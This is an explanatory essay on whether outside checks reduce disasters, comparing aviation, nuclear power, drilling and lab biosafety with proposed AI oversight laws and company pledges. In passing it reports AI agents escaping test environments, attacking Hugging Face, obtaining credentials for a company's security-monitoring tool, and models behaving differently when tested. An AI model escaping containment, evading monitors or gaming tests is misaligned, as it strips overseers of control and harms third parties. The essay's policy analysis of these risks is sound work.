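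#### What agents change

Programming may be the biggest exception to slow adoption. Amazon has directed its employees to use Kiro instead of competitors' tools, according to AI Digests, and the December outage shows that at least one engineer's agent could reach a live system. Hospitals, banks and power companies run on software, so an agent's mistake can reach them through a supplier's update even if they never chose to use AI. They would have no reason to apply their AI rules to that update.

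In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They were unimpressed by much of it, noting that the "single prompt" behind the project was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. When agents work this way, a damaging mistake is more likely to go unnoticed for hours, though the project doesn't show that hospitals or power companies will trust such agents with critical work.

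Existing rules also provide less protection than the essay suggests. The essay cites the EU's strict requirements for high-risk AI as one of the things slowing adoption, but the EU has since postponed most of these requirements.

The essay acknowledges that its optimism about accidents could be wrong. Competition might be unusually fierce. A company might become so large that its mistakes would hurt everyone, for instance if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and wiped the data on them. The essay treats this as a reason to prevent so much power from gathering in one company. A badly controlled agent might also escape and copy itself, though the essay considers this speculative. The essay does not analyze military AI, so it offers no reassurance about the example that could kill the most people.

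#### The authors' later replies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They still thought resilience was the right response to potentially catastrophic risks, and added that it mattered for more diffuse harms too.

In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government powers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* grants that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. It also says that power grids, hospitals, schools and small government agencies are poorly defended and "will be at real risk" from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The essay is about misuse, but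 weak defences also matter in an accident, because a hospital that can't work without its computers can be shut down by a bad update as well as by a criminal.

In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. He made the case for it again in October on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. The episode, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), introduces his view as the idea that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for their history to provide a road map.

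A critical forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right. The more serious difficulty is that resilience costs money. The essay writers' own reply to Thompson calls governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". A hospital that keeps paper forms, spare equipment and staff who can work without the software pays for them every year, even when nothing fails. Its managers can save that money by relying on the AI system alone, but if the system later fails, patients will bear most of the harm.

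## Have outside checks prevented disasters in other industries?

Airlines, nuclear plants and laboratories have worked under outside inspectors for decades. Most have become safer, but their equipment has improved too, so this doesn't prove that the inspectors helped. Researchers who study accidents disagree about whether any oversight can be good enough for the most dangerous systems.

### Two theories of accidents

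The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an interactively complex system as one whose parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. It describes a tightly coupled system as one in which a change in one part rapidly changes others.

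A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faults, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Engineers can test every part but not every combination. Staff have time to work out which combination they are facing if the coupling is loose, but if it is tight, the damage may spread before they understand it.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest. Engineers at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

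High reliability research began with organisations that seemed to disprove this. In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to study air traffic control, nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, which did hazardous work every day with few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, list the five practices that researchers now associate with such organisations:

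- preoccupation with failure, which includes treating near misses as lessons;
- reluctance to accept simple explanations of what went wrong;
- constant attention to how the work is actually going;
- commitment to resilience, meaning that staff keep correcting errors to limit the harm;
- deference to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

There is little evidence that an organisation can become safer by adopting these practices. Morales and colleagues found only 11 relevant studies in health care. In 32 children's hospitals that trained staff in the practices, serious safety events fell by 32% over three years. But a study that compared 18 American veterans' facilities using the practices with 121 others found no significant difference in serious events. Staff at the 18 facilities did report more safety events, which could help improve safety later.

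Dulac and colleagues criticise both theories. They point out that air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, since controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Its good record therefore fits Perrow's theory. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could delay landings in bad weather with few consequences, a freedom that a company in a race does not have.

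In their view, Perrow was wrong to consider only one remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They don't have to foresee every accident, since a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink. This seems the most useful of the three positions, because it gives outside inspectors something specific to ask for besides another layer of protection.

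### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of American nuclear weapons. The weapons were a demanding test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had discipline, large budgets and every reason to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces Sagan's comparison, which includes these differences:

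| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can good management prevent accidents? | Yes | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| How important is safety? | It comes first | It competes with other goals |
| What do backups do? | Make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | Add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, with help from simulations | Poorly, because people deny blame and misreport events |

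Sagan found a hidden history of close calls and concluded that the American system had all the features that normal accident theory describes. In the summary *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why safety is limited in such organisations: backups often share hidden faults, failures spread quickly, and people protecting narrow interests learn too little from near accidents.

Borrie gives examples of each problem. In 1961 a B-52 bomber jettisoned two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and a single low-voltage switch kept one from detonating after every other safety system had failed. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of a massive Soviet missile attack. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety measures in its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

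A defender of high reliability theory can answer that the last switch worked and that staff recognised the false alarm. But the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of an explosion were 1% a year, there would still be about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. Sagan argued that anyone who claims nuclear weapons can remain safe indefinitely should have to prove it.

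Outsiders could contribute little because the military controlled the records. The full number of American accidents, which ran into the thousands, became known only after freedom of information requests.

### Commercial aviation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes but can't write the rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend after a crash.

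Flying has become far safer under this system. MIT News reports that Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death for every 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Barnett credits better technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

Differences between countries suggest that technology isn't the whole explanation. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Airlines around the world buy most of their large jets from the same two manufacturers, so the choice of manufacturer is unlikely to explain the gap. Weak oversight might explain it, but so might older aircraft, worse runways or less training.

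Airlines that had passed the safety audit run by their trade association, IATA, had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines (IATA, 2026). The audit may have made airlines safer, or careful airlines may have been more willing and able to pass it.

Even in aviation, governments do not always complete accident investigations. An international treaty requires them to report on accidents, but IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) describes complaints that this leaves too few reports from which to draw recommendations.

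Africa completed the smallest share of reports, 19%, and had the highest accident rate. But Russia and its neighbours completed 81% and had 2.74 accidents per million flights in 2025, while North Asia completed 67% and had 0.16. A region with few accidents can learn from other countries' reports, so these figures can't show how much the reports improve safety.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX showed what can happen when a check loses its independence. Boeing modified an existing aircraft because designing a new one would have taken longer and cost more. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, the company gave this software more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing employees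 acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work, and that FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A congressional committee later revealed that, after the first crash, an internal FAA analysis had estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded them the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did.

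The case is strong evidence that a regulator can miss a deadly fault when the manufacturer checks its own work. But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while death rates fell, so the case doesn't prove that delegation always makes flying more dangerous. The Chinese decision shows the value of having more than one regulator with the power to ground a plane.

### Nuclear power

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the control room's instruments gave confusing readings. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had also misread the situation. Nobody passed a clear warning to the staff at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent US regulator, already existed but had no good system for spreading such lessons.

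Later in 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams visit each plant about every two years and grade how well the staff run it. INPO shares the grades with the heads of all the companies, so that those with bad results have to face their peers. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO is independent of any single plant but not of the industry, and it keeps its evaluations from the public.

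A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. This is better evidence that outside checks work than aviation's long decline in deaths, because the basic reactor designs hardly changed. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and companies replaced equipment, so the improvement wasn't all due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

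Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown gave INPO much more leverage to press for changes in the company's leadership.

The Soviet nuclear regulator lacked the independence and authority to make designers fix a dangerous flaw in the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down briefly increased its power. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was.

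The plant also had no full containment building like the one that kept most of the radioactive material inside at Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the two accidents was due to oversight and how much to engineering. The two overlap, because American regulators required containment buildings.

### Offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Government scientists estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed from the well before engineers sealed it. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had conflicting duties. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars from them, but was also responsible for policing their safety.

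The crew had run a pressure test to check whether the well was sealed, but misread the result. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that neither the regulator nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. More inspectors would not have solved the problem without an agreed standard for passing the test.

The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. This suggests that equipment and company culture were not the only causes. Britain had moved offshore safety regulation out of its energy department after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the kinds of work and the methods of counting deaths may have differed between the two regions,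 so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to independent regulation.

The US government later gave leasing, revenue collection and safety to separate agencies. No spill of that size has happened in American waters since, but none had happened in the decades before 2010 either, so the absence of another is weak evidence that the reform worked.

### Laboratory biosafety

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the site's damaged drains. It infected animals on eight farms. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had argued over who should pay.

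The agriculture ministry licensed and inspected work with animal viruses at Pirbright, and also funded much of the institute's research. After the leak, the government moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, which did not fund the research. The site has caused no known outbreak since, but it also has new laboratories and drains. With so few leaks at a single site, we can't tell which change mattered more.

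Governments took a more drastic step after smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978 and killed a medical photographer who worked in the same building. Over the next few years, laboratories around the world destroyed their smallpox stocks or handed them over, until only two officially held the virus. A laboratory without the virus can't leak it, so this evidently reduced the danger, whether or not inspections work. Dulac and colleagues prefer this kind of remedy to extra layers of protection.

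### Do inspections themselves reduce accidents?

The best direct evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. California's safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In a study published in *Science* in 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that weren't chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the inspections were assigned at random, better technology can't explain the difference.

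In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat report more honestly when they are independent of the factories they audit. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, many of whom falsely reported that their clients met the legal pollution limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The finding suggests a weakness in the White House accord, which has the auditor report to the AI company's own board.

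Neither study covered catastrophes, and the effect of inspections on very rare disasters is hard to measure. Suppose an industry has a disaster once every 50 years on average, and inspections halve that rate. The chance of going 50 years without a disaster would rise from about 37% to about 61%, so a disaster-free 50 years could be luck with or without inspections. The studies make it likely that competent, independent inspectors reduce common harms, but extending this to rare disasters requires a further assumption.

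### What carries over to AI?

Barkett and colleagues make the most detailed case for the comparison. They argue that AI companies are at risk of "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept breaches of safety rules because nothing terrible has followed. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, each successful flight with damaged seals made the next easier to approve. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

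This may be one reason OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alarm on 27 June 2026. Barkett and colleagues also compare the way AI companies define and run their own safety tests to Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX. They recommend an independent investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board and anonymous, blame-free incident reporting.

Barkett and colleagues admit that their three historical cases show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often that drift ends in disaster. AI companies are also much more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were, and changes to their safety policies could reflect learning rather than drift. To tell which, the researchers suggest checking whether the changes follow new safety findings or moves by competitors.

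Others take nuclear power as the model. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI companies are "hostages of one another", as nuclear operators were, and could learn from how that industry regulated itself. But American power companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a company that gives a frank warning may also reveal how far ahead it is. The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, INPO, was also backed by a government regulator that could close a plant, and American AI companies face no regulator with equivalent power.

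Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes OpenAI's former safety lead, who wants releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Perrow's warning about redundancy applies here, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Extra layers can still help, but only if an agent that gets into one can't use it to get past the others.

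If AI is a normal technology, as the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues, the safety record of older industries should be a good guide. But AI differs from those industries in several ways that affect how well checks work.

**Practice on small accidents.** Airline investigators can draw on decades of accidents, including 51 in 2025 among 38.7 million flights. Known AI containment failures are few and recent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry.

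An engineer can measure the damage to a seal, but AI researchers often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or harmless. Dulac and colleagues note that the organisations in the high reliability studies understood almost every technical aspect of their work. They contrast these organisations with the space shuttle programme, which had waivers for more than 3,000 of the shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components. AI developers are closer to the shuttle programme in this respect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) still recommends the high reliability ethos to AI researchers, along with public audits and outside criticism. Those habits may help people notice what they don't understand, but they can't supply the missing knowledge.

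Inspectors need agreed criteria for passing a test, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed the danger of working without them. Unlike a valve, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

AI may change too quickly for developers to learn from experience as other industries have. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it certified the 737 MAX, and still got it wrong. Operators of American nuclear reactors took about ten years to reduce emergency shutdowns to one a year per reactor. If AI developers release a new generation of models every six months, they will go through 20 generations in ten years, and lessons from the early ones may no longer apply. Barkett and colleagues add that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover and learn from it.

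AI investigators can rerun an incident many times under different conditions, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 incident, whereas aviation investigators can't repeat a crash to find out what the pilot would have done with a clearer warning. Investigators could therefore learn as much from a few AI accidents as from many plane crashes. But the developer holds both the records and the model, so outside investigators need its permission to rerun an incident.

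## Would stricter checks on AI help or do harm?

In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own industry, and members of Congress drafted three bills that would go further than any American law in force. Critics say such limits would protect big companies, help China or give the government too much power. Others think the proposals are far too weak.

### What Amodei proposes

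Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could break out, take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

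In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements, each of which addresses a different failure:

| Check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A company releases a model without looking for its dangers |
| Testing and audits | A company judges its own work too kindly |
| Embedded evaluators | Problems during training stay hidden inside the company |
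| A speed limit on self-improvement | Models improve faster than people can study them |
| Pacing the frontier | Competition pushes companies to move faster than their safety work |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI in August had six days and saw only part of the record. An evaluator already inside the company in May could have asked why agents were getting online and why nobody was monitoring the tests.

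An evaluator can report a danger but can't stop it. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Work on the next model would continue during the wait, but only with the help of older models. If a new model makes research 50% faster, the company could do in 60 days with it what takes 90 days without it, so a 90-day wait would delay the company by 30 days. Over six generations, the delays would add up to about six months. If each new model made research four times as fast, they would add up to more than 13 months. The rule would therefore slow a company most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks it would be most dangerous.

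Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei may lengthen later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). With a 50% speed-up, six such waits would delay progress by only about four weeks. Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but 14-day waits won't provide that much time.

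Extra time can be useful, though. Amodei says that delaying the training of its next model helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but an agent trying to escape needs only one of them.

### What OpenAI proposes

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits address a danger that better training might not remove. Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding (quoted in VandeHei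 and Allen).

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but later training can make a model much better at hacking while hardly changing its score. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore pose very different levels of danger.

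The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the actual danger. But Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where this limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair for now, because companies can't break the limit until it has a number.

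### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
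| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval first | Commerce secretary can block dangerous models |
| Direct limits on pace | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles releases. A company that gets informal approval now has no assurance that the government will apply the same test later.

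The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest proposal. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack never went on sale. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require some human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would close the legal gap that now mostly protects companies when an agent hacks someone.

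Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies are writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The bill's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. During that time, the government could stop a dangerous model but would have few people in place to alert it to one. The developer might not know either, as in July, when OpenAI didn't know that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

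### Would the rules protect big companies?

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a company with a single family of models. He also argues that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Evidence from Europe gives this objection some support. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI product. The higher figure is a third of annual revenue for a company that takes in €1 million, but about 0.003% for one that takes in €10 billion. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within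 a week of the EU starting to enforce its data protection law in 2018. The websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

A law can avoid most of this harm by exempting small companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, scaled its duties to the developer's size. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $10 million a year, a company just above that threshold would pay about 2% of its revenue, and a firm that adapted a small model for its own accounts department would pay nothing. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that requires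 an audit of every model.

Large companies can also capture the law by weakening it. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A month later Amodei wrote in an essay that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a lenient law would be unlikely to ask for either, but lawmakers have more reason to look at the draft than the essay.

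In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A speed limit that applies to every company can preserve the leader's position, even if the leader proposes it sincerely. This is a good reason for elected officials rather than companies to set the pace, but not for having no limit.

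### Would slower American companies hand the lead to China?

An American law can't slow a Chinese company. If the law delays American companies and a less careful developer reaches the most dangerous capabilities first, the delay has made the world less safe, and an authoritarian government may end up with the most powerful systems. A company that delays voluntarily can also fall behind less careful rivals at home. OpenAI says it paused training in September "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin.

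Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that from 2023 to 2025 Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A six-month delay, as in the example of six 90-day waits, would use up most of an average lead, while a 14-day wait would hardly affect it. However, the estimate covers released models, and American companies use stronger ones internally.

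Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Some chips may still reach China despite those controls. Congress held hearings in December about Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Nvidia's chief executive said he had been unaware of any diversion.

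When the leading AI developer slows down, its followers may slow down too, because they learn from its published methods and its models' answers. Stricter checks can also help protect the American lead over China. Spies who steal a model's trained parameters gain in a day what would otherwise have taken months, so the United States benefits from laws that make companies secure those parameters and checks that make laboratories find their own security flaws.

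Rivalry among American companies is an argument for a law that binds them all, but a common rule between countries requires an agreement that each side can verify. Amodei wants the United States to seek such an agreement, and notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for an attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

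### Would the rules miss models anyone can download?

Even if Congress passed all three bills and American companies obeyed them, a criminal could still download a Chinese model and remove its safeguards. If open models match today's best models in a year, the bills would keep today's most dangerous capabilities from that criminal for only a year. Rules that apply only to a few large companies would restrain the developers most willing to cooperate but not the least careful ones.

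This is a serious limit on what the bills could do about misuse. It matters less for containment failures like those in 2026, which happened while developers and their partners were testing powerful models. An open-weight model is in its developer's own data centre before release, so an inspector could test it there. Such testing is even more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't take it back once it is released. American law could require these tests of American open-weight developers, but testing foreign developers' models would need their governments' help.

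A delay also gives defenders time to repair their software, as they did after Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April. How much a delay helps depends on whether people use the time. A hospital that hasn't installed its updates after a year is as exposed as it would have been without the delay.

The exemption for small developers makes the open-weight problem worse. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Congress could base the exemption on a model's abilities instead of its owner's revenue. A small company with a dangerous model would then have to follow the rules, but it would also face the costs that Sacks warns about.

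### What would delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he considers the loss of AI's benefits one of the main harms of not building it. If his hopes are plausible, delaying AI might lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives depends largely on how bad a catastrophe could be. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevented one death in ten, introducing it a year later would lead to about 6 million more deaths. Avoiding a 0.075% chance of human extinction would save the same number of lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive now. On these assumptions, a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by a whole percentage point would prevent far more deaths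 than it caused. But if the worst plausible accident would kill 1 million people, even a one-year delay that removed the risk completely would cause more deaths than it prevented.

The calculation probably overestimates the harm the actual proposals would do. Requiring a wait before a new model works on its successor doesn't stop hospitals or drug companies from using the models they already have. New medicines also need trials on people, which often take years, so delaying a model by a month won't necessarily delay a cure by a month. A licensing system that held up every new medical tool would be much harder to defend.

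### Could governments abuse the power to block AI?

A government that can block unsafe models can also use safety as a pretext to block models it dislikes. It might delay a company whose owner funds the opposition, or demand access to private conversations in return for a licence. If only a few approved companies could build advanced AI, a government could pressure them all at once. Licensing can also reduce competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues helps prevent a concentration of power.

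Leaving the companies alone doesn't spread this power very widely either, because a handful of executives then make the same decisions without answering to voters or courts. Lawmakers could also limit an official's power by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a quick appeal to a judge and an order that expires after 30 days unless the official proves the danger again. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would combine strong oversight with due process. The emergency power she proposes is for dangers that are both serious and immediate, which makes it harder to use beyond its purpose than a power to approve or refuse every release.

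Who does the testing also matters. If the same official examines a model and decides whether it can be sold, it is hard to tell a technical judgement from a political one. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) favours "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations. A judge could compare their reports with the government's reasons. But if the companies chose and paid these organisations, the tests could become as unreliable as the pollution audits in Gujarat were before researchers changed who paid for them.

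### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some people have already lost jobs to AI, seen fake videos of themselves, or lost a child after the child had long conversations with a chatbot. Critics of the catastrophe debate fear that it draws attention away from these people. Legislatures can pass only a limited number of laws each year, and a company may prefer to discuss whether its product could end the world because that is more flattering than discussing whether it discriminates against job applicants.

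Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Their three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, found that the headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion, however, and a minister with a small staff may still have to choose which of these risks to work on.

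Some checks help with both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. An evaluator inside a company can notice both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that leaves its sandbox. Liability for a model's unintended actions would help the owner of a small website that an agent had damaged, even if nobody thought the damage catastrophic. A limit on perplexity would not help someone already harmed by a model that stays within the limit.

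### The case for stopping

Some critics think all these proposals are much too mild. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and advises stopping the car. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow it from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after learning of the 14-day wait, he revised the lower speed to 85.

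The main argument for a halt is that developers can't choose a safe pace without knowing where the danger begins. Supporters believe that nobody knows at what capability an AI system could escape for good, that developers can't reliably check what a model would do once it was strong enough to escape, and that people may get no second chance. Mowshowitz thinks the safety standards Anthropic wants its rivals to copy are "woefully inadequate", even if the company's example improves other firms' behaviour.

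Some want an international ban. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and call for a treaty that would ban anyone from running nine or more of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They set the limit that low because better methods could make a dangerous system possible with fewer chips.

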